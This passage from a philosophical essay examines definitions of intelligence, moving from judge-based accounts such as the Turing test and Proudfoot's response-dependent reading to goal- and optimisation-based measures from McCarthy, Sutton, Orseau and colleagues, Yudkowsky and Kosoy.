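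The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone distinguishes two kinds of circularity. An account is *analytically circular* if it uses the concept it is an account of. It is *inferentially circular* if we would have to find out whether the concept applies before we could tell whether the account's conditions hold. The account "x is intelligent if and only if suitable humans *know* that x is intelligent" is inferentially circular. Nobody can know something false, so to confirm that the judges know x is intelligent, we would first have to confirm that x is intelligent. (J) requires only that they judge x to be intelligent, and we can find out what they judge by asking them, even if their judgement is false. (J) is therefore analytically circular but not inferentially circular, provided we can pick out the suitable humans and conditions without relying on (J).

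Even so, judgements of intelligence seem to differ from judgements of red because people can usually give reasons for them. Someone who says one mouse is cleverer than another might point out that it searched the rooms in a sensible order, whereas someone who says a tomato is red usually has no reason except that it looks red. In the maze experiments, such reasons affected people's ratings, so perhaps a definition could state the reasons and leave out the judges.

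McDowell holds, as Boghossian and Velleman report, that nobody can specify the response that comic things provoke without mentioning the comic, so the circularity is unavoidable. A defender of (J) could similarly answer that the reasons people give for calling things intelligent have nothing in common except the verdict they lead to. That may be true, but the conclusion would be justified only after people had looked for a common feature and failed to find one. In the mazes, at least, good planning is a promising candidate.

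Boghossian and Velleman also suspect that the link between being red and looking red seems obvious because people confuse it with a weaker truth, that a thing is *to be described* as red if and only if it looks red under standard conditions. This would be a sensible convention even if, as they believe, objects don't really have the colours we see. We could similarly agree to call a machine intelligent when suitable people judge it so. Lawyers or journalists might find that useful. But the convention wouldn't show that those machines are intelligent, just as the colour convention doesn't show that cherries have the colour they appear to have.

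### Turing's substitute question

The regress arises only because the judges' verdict contains the word "intelligent". In Turing's 1950 game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes it, an interrogator instead exchanges messages with a person and a machine, known only as X and Y, and has to decide which is the person. The machine tries to mislead the interrogator, and the person tries to help. Turing considered "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he asked whether a digital computer could do well in this game. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

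Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, takes Turing to be defining a thing as intelligent if and only if the judge can't tell it from a person. Substituting this definition for the word "intelligent" in the judge's verdict changes nothing, because the verdict is "X is the person", which doesn't contain the word. The organisers can also check this verdict, since they know which contestant is human, but nobody has a similar way to check "X is intelligent".

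Turing's test avoids circularity by asking the judges about something other than intelligence, so an intelligent machine could fail it. The machine could give itself away by being too good at arithmetic or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, by refusing on moral grounds to lie when asked "Are you a machine?" Turing accepted this and claimed only that passing is sufficient for intelligence.

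Treating the test as only a sufficient condition answers the complaint that it is unfair to creatures unlike us. But a sufficient condition is much less than a definition. The dog and the bacterium in the test battery both fail immediately, so the test can't rank one above the other. The thermostat also fails, but because intelligent things can fail too, this doesn't show whether the thermostat is intelligent.

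Block asks what Turing's substitute is for. If we want to know whether a machine is good at diagnosing pneumonia, we should watch it diagnose pneumonia. The test had also been a poor guide for research, because the programs that did best at it had led nowhere. (Block wrote this in the 1990s. Language models have not been a dead end, though their builders were not mainly trying to win Turing's game.) Block thinks Turing was mostly after conceptual clarification. Turing had already replaced the vague idea of a mechanical procedure with the exact idea of a Turing machine, which was an unusually successful explication in Carnap's sense. Block thinks Turing hoped to do the same for intelligence, and that the attempt failed because the test depends on a judge.

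### Choosing the judge

Block's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Turing's definition depends on a judge's verdict but doesn't specify how to choose the judge.
2. A leading authority on intelligent machines might always recognise them, for example by knowing which problems they get right and people get wrong. So a machine can be intelligent and fail.
3. A stupid judge, or one who had never come across modern technology, might think that a radio was intelligent. So a machine can pass without being intelligent.
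4. To rule out such judges, we could require that the judge know something about computers and be good at thinking, or better, good at thinking about thinking.
5. But "good at thinking" is a mental term, and the point of the test was to define intelligence without mental terms.
6. Besides, with judges as good as that, we don't need the game. We could just ask them which contestants think.
7. The definition then becomes "A machine thinks if our best thinkers (about thinking) think it thinks."
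8. This sounds like a platitude but is false, because "even our best thinkers are fallible". Their verdict can make it rational for the rest of us to believe that the machine thinks, and no more than that.

Block had seen something close to step 3 happen. In 1991 he was a referee at a Boston Computer Museum contest billed as the first Turing test, where five of the ten judges took one of the programs for a human. The program was a variant of ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum had written to imitate a psychiatrist. One version of ELIZA for home computers was only 200 lines long. ELIZA searches each message for key words on a ranked list. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" gets a stock reply about fathers. The program also changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you" so it can return a statement as a question, and it stores sentences containing "my" to use later when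 it finds no key word.

The rules limited each program to a topic and forbade trick questions. But the winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", which covers almost anything, and Block admits that the referees didn't enforce the ban. Most of the judges knew little about computers and couldn't think of any trick questions. One judge tripped the program up by accident, with a sentence ending in "aren't you?", which the program's rules for swapping pronouns couldn't handle.

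Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. We could choose judges without mentioning their minds, for example by drawing a hundred names from the electoral roll, and the definition would not be circular. But then we would have no particular reason to trust their verdict, and the 1991 judges show what can go wrong. If we add that people on the electoral roll are mostly intelligent enough to judge, we have a reason to trust them, but step 5 applies again.

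Step 5 is a problem even for someone who isn't trying to get rid of mental terms. If intelligent people decide who is intelligent, themselves included, the definition is viciously circular because it can leave undecided who the intelligent people are. Suppose there are only four people. Anna and Ben judge themselves and each other intelligent, and think Carl and Dora are fools. Carl and Dora think the reverse. The rule is that someone is intelligent if and only if the intelligent people judge them to be. It holds equally well whether the intelligent people are Anna and Ben or Carl and Dora. To choose between the pairs, we need something outside the rule, such as how well each pair solves problems, and that would then mostly determine who counts as intelligent.

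The standard reply to step 8 is that ideal judges in ideal conditions could not be wrong. If they are ideal because they always get intelligence right, we can't identify them without already knowing what is intelligent, and the definition becomes inferentially circular in Humberstone's sense. If "ideal" means well informed, patient and free of bias, we can identify them, but such people can still be mistaken. A group of patient, unbiased judges might talk for an hour with a lookup-table machine and declare it intelligent. On learning how it worked, most would probably say that they had been wrong, rather than that the machine had been intelligent until they looked inside.

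Block concedes in the last step, however, that agreement among good judges can be good evidence that a machine is intelligent, even if it can't make the machine intelligent. A contract that leaves the question of AGI to experts needs only such evidence, as long as nobody treats their verdict as a definition.

### From ten judges to several hundred

The 1991 result is weaker than it sounds because it came from only ten judges. If five out of ten take a program for a human, the proportion in the wider population could easily be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that trials of two later programs were also too small to show how an average interrogator would do. Cleverbot fooled more than half its judges in 2011, and Eugene Goostman fooled 33% in 2014, which led to claims that it had passed the Turing test. The encyclopedia adds that the 70% and the five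 minutes are part of Turing's prediction, not of the test, so we can make the test as demanding as we like.

The trial in Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) doesn't have this weakness. Its 284 participants were undergraduates and people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then chose which was the person, so guessing would pick the program half the time. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a shy young person familiar with internet culture, as the person 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instruction, 56% of the time. They chose GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 21% of the time and ELIZA 23%.

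By the standard of Turing's prediction, a program passes if it wins at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 won 36% of the time without the instruction to play a character, and twice as often with it. It is hard to believe that telling a model to sound shy makes it more intelligent. The score evidently measures how human the model seems, which depends on its manner as well as its abilities.

A defender of the test can reply that keeping up a character under questioning is itself difficult. A student who fails an exam for lack of trying may still be able to pass it, and if passing is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, the 36% doesn't count against the 73%. This reply is fair, but we still have to decide whether five minutes of convincing small talk is enough for intelligence. The interrogators weren't asked that, so their answers can't settle it.

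A variant of ELIZA fooled half the judges in 1991, while ELIZA itself won less than a quarter of its games in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the events differed in format and the 1991 sample was tiny, but the lower score is what we would expect if ordinary people had become harder to fool.

### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

In a 1948 report, two years before the paper that made the game famous, Turing wrote that how far we regard an object as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the object's properties. If we can explain and predict what it does, he added, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". The same section, titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept", describes an early version of the game. One person plays chess against another person and against a "paper machine", somebody who follows written rules as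 a computer would, and tries to tell which is which. Turing said that he had tried something like this and that telling them apart could be quite difficult.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing used "emotional concept" to mean what philosophers now call a *response-dependent concept*, one that applies to a thing because of how suitable observers respond to it. Some philosophers think colour concepts work this way. She bases her reading partly on the design of Turing's game. He hid the contestants, had the machine try to fool the interrogator, and made the result depend on whether it succeeded. If he had only wanted to test the machine's behaviour, he could have given it a set of problems.

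Other scholars read the 1948 passage as a warning against prejudice. The wording gives them some support, since Turing wrote about what we *regard* as intelligent and about a temptation to *imagine* intelligence, and we could be wrong in both cases. But if he thought these responses mislead us, it is odd that he later based a test on them.

We can ask whether the criterion is a good one, whatever Turing intended. In Proudfoot's version, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game played in the actual world with no limits on topic. Like Turing, she offers this only as a sufficient condition.

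She argues that a criterion of this kind can be objective in the sense that the rules of the game can screen out individual bias, even though what it describes isn't independent of human minds. The interrogator can't see the machine and so can't mark it down for its looks. An interrogator who tends to see minds everywhere will see one in both contestants, which helps neither. A criterion with specified judges and conditions also differs from a poll of the public, which Turing thought an absurd way to settle whether machines can think.

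The phrase "appears intelligent" brings back the word that Turing's game had removed, so Proudfoot's version is analytically circular, while Turing's question to the judge was not. Replacing the phrase with "passes for human" would change the meaning, because people can seem human without seeming clever. The whimsical program of 1991 probably fooled its judges in this way, since human beings are often flippant and evasive. A contestant can also seem too clever to be human, like the one whose knowledge of Shakespeare persuaded a judge that she must be a machine.

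The restriction to the actual world is meant to exclude the lookup-table machine. Turing knew that such a machine was possible in theory, but he was interested in machines that people could build. The restriction does exclude it, because even if every message were only twenty characters long, typed with 26 letters and a space, the machine would have to store replies to about 4 × 10²⁸ possible opening messages. But this excludes the machine for being too big, when the problem seems to be that it doesn't think. Block argues that if passing the test were what we meant by intelligence, an unintelligent machine that passes would be as impossible as a married bachelor, even in a universe with different laws of physics.

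Proudfoot's criterion can survive this objection because it doesn't claim to give the meaning of "intelligent". It then amounts to a conjecture that any machine people can actually build is intelligent if it passes the game. Giant tables don't threaten this conjecture because people can't build them, but small programs full of tricks do exist, and they threaten it if the interrogators are inexperienced enough.

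That makes the restriction to average interrogators, meaning those with no special knowledge of machines, the more important of the two. It avoids Block's fifth step, because "average" is a statistical term and doesn't require that anyone be good at thinking. It also excludes experts who would always recognise a machine. There is some protection against gullibility too, since interrogators in early contests were very suspicious because they were more afraid of mistaking a machine for a person than the reverse.

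Even a suspicious interrogator needs to know what to ask, and what an average person knows about chatbots has changed a great deal. Suppose a program would have fooled the average interrogator of 1991 but not the average interrogator of 2025. By Proudfoot's criterion, the program was intelligent in 1991 but no longer meets the condition in 2025, even though its code hasn't changed. A definition of red based on normal eyesight has this problem much less, because normal eyesight changes little between generations. We could fix the criterion to the average interrogator of one particular year, but any year would be arbitrary. The obvious reason to prefer a later year is that people have become better at recognising unintelligent machines, but this assumes that whether a machine is intelligent doesn't depend on their judgement.

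So response-dependence is a better account of how we *attribute* intelligence than of intelligence itself. Turing's remark about our state of mind and training is true of attributions, as the history of these contests confirms.

### Minsky's borrowed standard

Minsky described AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. This formula has no judge and no regress, but it relies on the word "intelligence" as applied to people to say something about machines. A research field can be described this way without harm, just as an engineer can aim to build something that flies as birds do without first defining flight. If we use the formula to define intelligence in machines, however, we need an understanding of intelligence in people that it doesn't provide. It also can't be applied to people, because "a person is intelligent if they do things that would require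 intelligence if a person did them" is viciously circular.

We often know which tasks take intelligence in a person, so it might be worth relying on that knowledge in a definition. But a task can require intelligence of a person and not of something that does it differently. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person some intelligence, so by Minsky's formula a pocket calculator has it too. The river in the test battery also passes. It reaches the sea because water runs downhill, but a person who had to find a way there from a mountain spring, through unmapped country, would need to think about it.

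It is also unclear how to apply the formula to things that no person does. Bats, for example, steer by the echoes of their own cries. Whether this would require intelligence in a human depends on what equipment we imagine the human having, and with the right equipment it might require none.

We could repair the formula by saying that the machine must do the task in the way that requires intelligence in people. This excludes the calculator and the river, but we then need to know which ways of doing things are intelligent, which was the original question.

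### A definition with interchangeable judges

In the 2025 paper *On the definition of intelligence*, which shares its title with the blog essay discussed earlier, Kei-Sing Ng tries to keep the useful part of Turing's idea without tying it to human beings. Ng's "species-agnostic" definition is that intelligence is the ability to take some examples of a concept and produce more examples of it. For instance, given some pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, an intelligent system can produce more in that style.

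The formal version relies on *distinguishers*. A distinguisher f gives every item a score between 0 and 1. Let S be the set of given examples, Ŝ the set that the system produces, F the collection of distinguishers we have chosen, and σ a rule for combining many scores into one, such as taking their average. Then

Δ(S, Ŝ) = the largest value, over all f in F, of | σ(scores f gives to S) − σ(scores f gives to Ŝ) |.

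The system is ε-intelligent for that concept if Δ is no greater than a chosen tolerance ε. Suppose two critics score pictures by how genuine they look. One gives the real pictures an average of 0.90 and the system's pictures 0.85, a gap of 0.05. The other gives them 0.90 and 0.60, a gap of 0.30. Δ is the larger gap, 0.30, so the system fails at a tolerance of 0.10.

Ng obtains the Turing test as a special case in which the concept is human conversation and the distinguishers are human judges. With other distinguishers, the definition does not have to involve people. In a sequence puzzle, the distinguisher can be a rule that accepts only the continuation produced by the shortest program. In an environment with rewards, it can be the reward signal.

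The definition avoids the regress for the same reason that Turing's game does. The critics in the example decide whether a picture looks like Studio Ghibli's work, not whether the system is intelligent. Whether the definition is neutral between species depends on what we put into F. If F includes human critics, the definition is no more neutral than (J).

Block's difficulty about the judge recurs in the choice of F. Ng says that this choice is not arbitrary, because concepts become common by being useful in some environment, of which human needs are only one example, and because the distinguishers must be accurate enough for the tolerance we have set. A critic who is wrong by 0.05 can't certify a system to within 0.01, so human judges are of little use for systems that far surpass them. These constraints are sensible, but many choices of F satisfy them. Ng also remarks that finding a concept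 whose distinguishers can't separate it from the data is "itself an act of intelligence", so the definition can't measure intelligence until someone has already used it to find such a concept.

The definition also misclassifies some systems, even when no human is involved. If a system simply copies the examples it receives, then Ŝ is the same as S, every distinguisher gives both sets the same scores, and Δ is exactly 0. By this definition, an office photocopier is perfectly intelligent for any concept whose examples fit on a sheet of paper. Ng accepts something close to this, allowing that systems that rely on memorising can count as intelligent and treating a species that produces many generations of offspring as expressing intelligence. This again ranks the bacterium near the top, as counting offspring did. Ng reserves "more general intelligence" for systems that manage a wider range of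 concepts, but a photocopier can copy examples of a very wide range of concepts. Requiring the products to differ from the examples would exclude the photocopier, but we would then need a further distinguisher to decide how much difference is enough.

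## Replacing the judge with goals and optimisation

After each attempt to repair the judge-based definition, we still needed to know what the judges should look for. We could instead leave the judges out and look at what a thing achieves. McCarthy did this in 2007 when he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". His 1955 description of AI had still mentioned what people would call intelligent. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), the interviewer speaks of using computers to "imitate" intelligence, and McCarthy objects to the word. He says we relate intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them.

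McCarthy presumably wrote "computational part" because success also depends on other things, such as strength. If two people have the same good plan for getting a piano upstairs but only one is strong enough to carry it out, they are equally intelligent at that task by this definition. McCarthy also thinks that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees, so he doesn't give a yes-or-no answer to whether a machine is intelligent. He would call a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performs impressively on a task that needs only well-understood mechanisms.

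We can't apply the definition, however, until we know which things have goals. People can tell us theirs, but bacteria and thermostats can't.

### What it takes to have a goal

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, took up this question in a 2016 essay. According to *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's reading notes on the essay, Sutton took his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett holds that whether an object has a goal depends both on the object and on the *stance* an observer takes towards it, meaning the kind of explanation the observer uses. People who live in a house do best to think of their thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, proposed that a goal-achieving system is one "more usefully understood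 in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms".

If we add this to McCarthy's definition, the same thermostat can have a little intelligence for the residents and none for the technician. So the definition depends on an observer again. It isn't circular, because the observer only has to find a description useful, not decide whether anything is intelligent. But which things have goals still depends on which descriptions people find useful.

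The goal of many computer programs seems easier to identify, because it is whatever reward the designer wrote down. In a discussion published by AIhub, another participant suggested that an agent trying to maximise reward in a general enough setting would become generally intelligent, and Sutton agreed that this was "not unfair". But no designer wrote down a reward for bacteria or animals, so a definition that covers them needs another way to identify their goals.

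A defender of Sutton's answer can reply that usefulness for prediction is a fact about the system, whoever discovers it. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and this is an objective fact about salt even though it also involves the liquid. Similarly, a strong chess program's opponent can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves, and so could anyone else with the same knowledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses this kind of prediction in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He says it is useful when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow range of final results.

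This reply works only if we specify the predictor's knowledge and computing power. Yudkowsky concedes that a sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention goals. Sutton's definition would then imply that, relative to that mind, humans have no goals and therefore no intelligence, but any definition of intelligence has to count humans as intelligent.

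### Calculating whether something is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replaced the human observer with an artificial one and specified how it reasons. It compares two kinds of description. A *device* description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An *agent* description gives a goal, and the observer works out which outputs would best achieve it. The observer starts with even odds, watches the system and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

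P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

Here A is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the agent descriptions considered. D is the same average over device descriptions. In the general version of the theory, shorter descriptions get more weight in each average.

Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples. If we describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws are a better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, the part that proposes moves, clearly counts as an agent. A mechanical description of it would be mostly an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The lookup-table machine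 from the test battery would also count as an agent, because its table is enormous and its apparent goal, to hold a sensible conversation, is easy to state.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chose the triangle's path. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it, whereas an agent headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to the path. Lower numbers mean higher probabilities, and a difference of 1 means one description made the path about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

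| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

These results are sensible, but they don't rank the routes by intelligence. The direct route to the magenta balloon favours "agent" by about 900 to 1, while the clumsy route to the blue one favours it by nearly 100,000 to 1. The blue balloon was harder to reach, so a simple reactive rule was less likely to get there by coincidence. The calculation shows whether it helps to attribute a goal to the triangle, but we would still need a separate measure of how good the triangle is at achieving that goal.

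The verdict also depends on which agents the observer considers. On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for a different one. An observer who considers only agents with a single fixed goal gets 92.1 for "agent" and 64.5 for "device", which favours "device" by about a trillion to one. If the observer also considers agents that occasionally switch goals, the figure for "agent" on the same path falls to 30.3, which favours "agent" by about 700 trillion to one.

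An observer with unlimited computing power can also redescribe any agent as a device, because its list of possible devices contains every program, including programs that take a goal and work out how to achieve it. The redescription adds only the fixed length of one such program, and this limits the advantage of the agent description however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising device descriptions for running time, which would put the redescription at a disadvantage again. They also mention that the observer's starting assumptions could reflect its own computing limits and background knowledge.

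This makes Yudkowsky's point about the powerful mind precise. Goals are useful to observers who can't calculate everything. The observer need not be human, and Orseau and colleagues call their definition "mostly non-anthropocentric", though they describe the resulting probability as subjective. If we state the observer's assumptions in full, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. But somebody has to choose those assumptions, and a reasonable-looking choice can reverse the verdict, as the path with the change of course shows.

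*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. It starts from a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which others. A variable is goal-directed with respect to a given goal to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that it optimises that goal. The thermostat's switch can be highly goal-directed with respect to room temperature, but not with respect to the electricity bill. The result still depends on someone's choice of variables and goals.

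### Does the choice of frame make agency arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs to pursue that goal. They argue that we can't check whether a system meets any of these conditions without first making a commitment that facts about the system don't settle. They call the set of these commitments a *reference frame*.

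The boundary between a system and its surroundings is the easiest case. Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model. A fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

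Goals cause the most trouble for a definition of intelligence. Suppose we try to infer a system's reward from its behaviour by looking for rewards that would make the behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for every outcome always works, because then no action is better than any other. We can also say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and we can even choose a goal that a rock achieves by doing nothing. To exclude such goals we need an extra principle, such as preferring simple explanations, and Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame.

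Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which goes further than their examples justify. Two frames can give different verdicts without being equally good. They themselves suggest that we might choose between frames by predictive power, and they leave the comparison of such principles to later research. Saying that the rock's goal is to seem to be a rock predicts nothing beyond its staying where it is. Some systems may also count as agents in every frame with any predictive merit. A person would probably be one, with or without the stick. The argument is informal, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge, and we would need a precise theory of frames to know how many cases are really in doubt.

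They also leave open whether intelligence requires agency at all. If it doesn't, intelligence could depend less on the frame than agency does. But this wouldn't help a definition in terms of goals, which requires something that has the goals.

### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's proposal is to measure how far a process pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. His measure, *optimisation power*, is

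OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes ranked at least as high as x / number of possible outcomes).

Optimisation power depends on the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one a process produces. Each time that share halves, the optimisation power rises by one bit. If a process produces the best of 1,024 possible outcomes, the share is 1/1,024 and the optimisation power is 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, uses the second best of eight outcomes as an example. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the optimisation power is 2 bits.

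No judge appears in the formula, but it needs an order of preference, and the score depends on who supplies that order. A ball rolling down a staircase of 1,024 steps could in principle come to rest on any of them, and it ends up on the lowest. If we prefer lower steps, the ball scores 10 bits, as much as a chess player who finds the best of 1,024 possible plans. If we prefer higher steps, the ball scores 0 bits, because every possible outcome is at least as good as the actual one.

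We might try to infer the ball's own preference from where balls usually end up, and use that as the standard. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that this "gets a bit circular", since anything scores well when judged by its typical behaviour. For example, whatever sequence comes up in thirty coin tosses scores a full 30 bits if we assume a mind that wanted exactly that sequence.

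Yudkowsky rules out the coin by requiring that attributing a preference to a system shorten our total description of what happens, including the words needed to describe the preference. Specifying a random sequence of thirty tosses takes about 30 bits, so saying that a mind wanted the sequence saves nothing. The ball passes this test, because "it prefers lower steps" is short and predicts where any number of balls will end up. But Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description that avoids talk of optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, we needn't say that it wants to. Similarly, "balls roll downstairs" predicts as much as the ball's supposed preference does, so the ball is not an optimiser.

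He calls this requirement "epistemic" because whether a better description is available depends on what the observer knows. A commenter on his essay applies this to draughts. A computer can play the game perfectly by following a fixed procedure, as predictably as water runs downhill, so playing draughts would seem to require no optimisation power. Another commenter replies that a problem still requires optimisation even if somebody knows the solution. That seems right, but it also means we can't dismiss the ball merely because we know in advance where it will go.

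### What would have happened anyway

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which is rarely true in real situations. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore replaces the fraction with the probability of doing at least as well *by default*, meaning if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. This gives another reason not to credit the ball. If the default includes gravity, the ball was practically certain to reach the bottom, so its optimisation power is close to 0 bits instead of 10.

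The default is harder to specify in other cases. One commenter notes that obtaining a bottle of water is trivial if there is one on the table and extraordinarily difficult if you have to make it from raw matter, and argues that choosing a default that captures this difference is "the entire problem". A default that includes gravity but not the chess player's brain gives the sensible answer for the ball and the player. But the brain also follows physical laws, and we seem to leave it out because we already think of it as the thing that is optimising.

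Yudkowsky observes that people tend to use themselves as the baseline. A solution that is obvious to a human seems probable, so it gets little credit, though a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it. He thinks this partly explains why people say that machines aren't intelligent at all, since machines that perform worse than a human would without trying seem to have achieved less than nothing. Measured against random outcomes, the same machines may achieve a great deal. Random outcomes are therefore the better standard for a definition meant to be independent of people, though we still have to decide what to randomise.

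The formula also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose one person receives 99 pounds and another receives 1 pound, and for each the alternatives were 0 and 100. The formula gives both about 0.6 bits, because each has the second best of three outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries a version that accounts for the sizes of these differences, but that version's results depend on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome has no chance of occurring. The review ends without a satisfactory measure.

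### Efficiency across many domains

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and never equated it with optimisation power alone. When a reader asked what distinguished optimisation power from wealth, he answered that bits of optimisation in some arbitrary domain were not what he meant by intelligence. "Cross-domain" refers to breadth. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* gives the example that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" is meant to deal with the adult who suddenly receives ten billion dollars, which increases their optimisation power but not their intelligence.

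MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* makes this more explicit, defining intelligence as "optimization power divided by resources used". Taken literally, the division overcorrects for resources. An adult with 10,000 dollars might bring about outcomes worth 20 bits, and the same adult with ten billion dollars might manage 30 bits. Optimisation power per dollar would fall from 0.002 to 0.000000003, so by this measure the adult would become over 600,000 times less intelligent. This happens because each extra bit requires an outcome half as likely to occur by chance, so bits increase slowly while resources can increase without limit.

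A better version would compare what different agents can do with the same resources. The adult would then count as equally intelligent before and after the gift, since they would do the same with any given sum. MIRI presents its definition as imprecise and provisional, so this change probably fits what it intended. McCarthy reasons similarly about computing. He says Deep Blue used many millions of times as much computation as a human player, and concludes that its designers did not understand the mechanisms people use. With equal computation, the chess program would do much worse than the person, which roughly matches the commonsense ranking.

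We then have to decide what counts as a resource. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence* argues that something is a resource only if spending it on one goal prevents you from spending it on another, so what counts depends on your goals. Another reader of his earlier essay calls wealth a way of "outsourcing intelligence", since a person can buy a phone that clever engineers designed. McCarthy's phrase "computational part" doesn't exclude this, because the engineers' thinking is computation. To exclude it, we have to draw the boundary around the person's own head. That is the natural place for it, but according to Abel and colleagues, the system itself doesn't determine where the boundary goes.

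It is also hard to decide how much earlier optimisation to count. A summary of Yudkowsky's *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* allows us to divide a system's optimisation power by the optimisation that previously went into the system, as well as by the resources it uses. That seems fair for a chess program whose abilities came largely from its programmers. But an adult's brain is the product of a long evolutionary history and some years of school. If we divide by all of that, the adult may be left with little intelligence of their own.

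Measuring breadth also requires a list of domains. In a footnote, MIRI suggests fixing a standard range of preferences and environments and weighting it towards "our concerns". Success at science would count for more than success at abstract painting, and success in the solar system would count for more than success inside a black hole. This weighting is sensible if we want to know which machines will matter to us, but, like the use of Wikipedia as background data, it makes the measure depend on human interests. The main alternative is to average over all environments using a mathematical rule.

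### Comparing a policy with random policies

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that avoids some of these choices by comparing policies instead of outcomes. In one version, we take an agent's policy, a goal and a set of beliefs about the environment, and draw other policies at random by picking programs, with short programs more likely. The agent's intelligence is then

g = −log₂ P(a random policy is expected to do at least as well).

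If one random policy in 1,024 would do as well, g is 10 bits. A single lucky result doesn't raise g, because the comparison uses expected success. The ball scores very low even if lower positions count as better, because "always go down" is a short program that a random draw would often produce.

In another version, nobody has to supply the goal. A policy has an intelligence of at least g if there is some goal and some set of beliefs for which every policy π′ that does as well satisfies

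C(π′) ≥ (cost of specifying the goal) + (cost of specifying the beliefs) + g,

where C measures a policy's complexity. The original policy obviously does as well as itself, so g can't be greater than its own complexity minus the two costs. This prevents us from inventing goals to flatter a system. A rock's policy is so simple that nothing is left once we have paid for any goal at all. If we credit a machine that prints a long random string with wanting to print that string, specifying the goal costs about as much as the string itself, and g is again close to zero.

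This answers the question about the ball better than Yudkowsky's formula does, and it doesn't rely on anyone finding a description useful. But we still have to choose how to measure complexity. If C is program length, it depends on the reference machine, as Kolmogorov complexity does. Length alone also undervalues short programs that need a lot of computation. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation is quite short, although no computer could finish running it, and g can't exceed its length. Kosoy's measure can use a C that also counts computing resources, but then we have to decide how many bits of length to count for each second of computing. In practice, nobody can search all policies, goals and beliefs to find a dog's score.

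### Rivers, bacteria and natural selection

If a river were trying to reach the sea, we might expect it to cross a low ridge when that would save hundreds of kilometres. Instead, it fills the valley behind the ridge until the water spills over. The rule that water runs downhill predicts this, but a goal of reaching the sea doesn't, so Orseau's method and Yudkowsky's conditions both correctly exclude the river. Of these definitions, only the bare formula for optimisation power, with a preference for low places, gives the river a high score.

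Under these definitions, the thermostat is a borderline agent with a tiny range of abilities, which is compatible with the likely popular verdict of "none, or next to none". A very small positive score need not be a problem, since the engineer James Albus, quoted by MIRI, wanted a definition of intelligence to cover everything from a thermostat to the most sophisticated possible computer. It matters more that the thermostat scores below the bacterium, and the definitions don't guarantee this.

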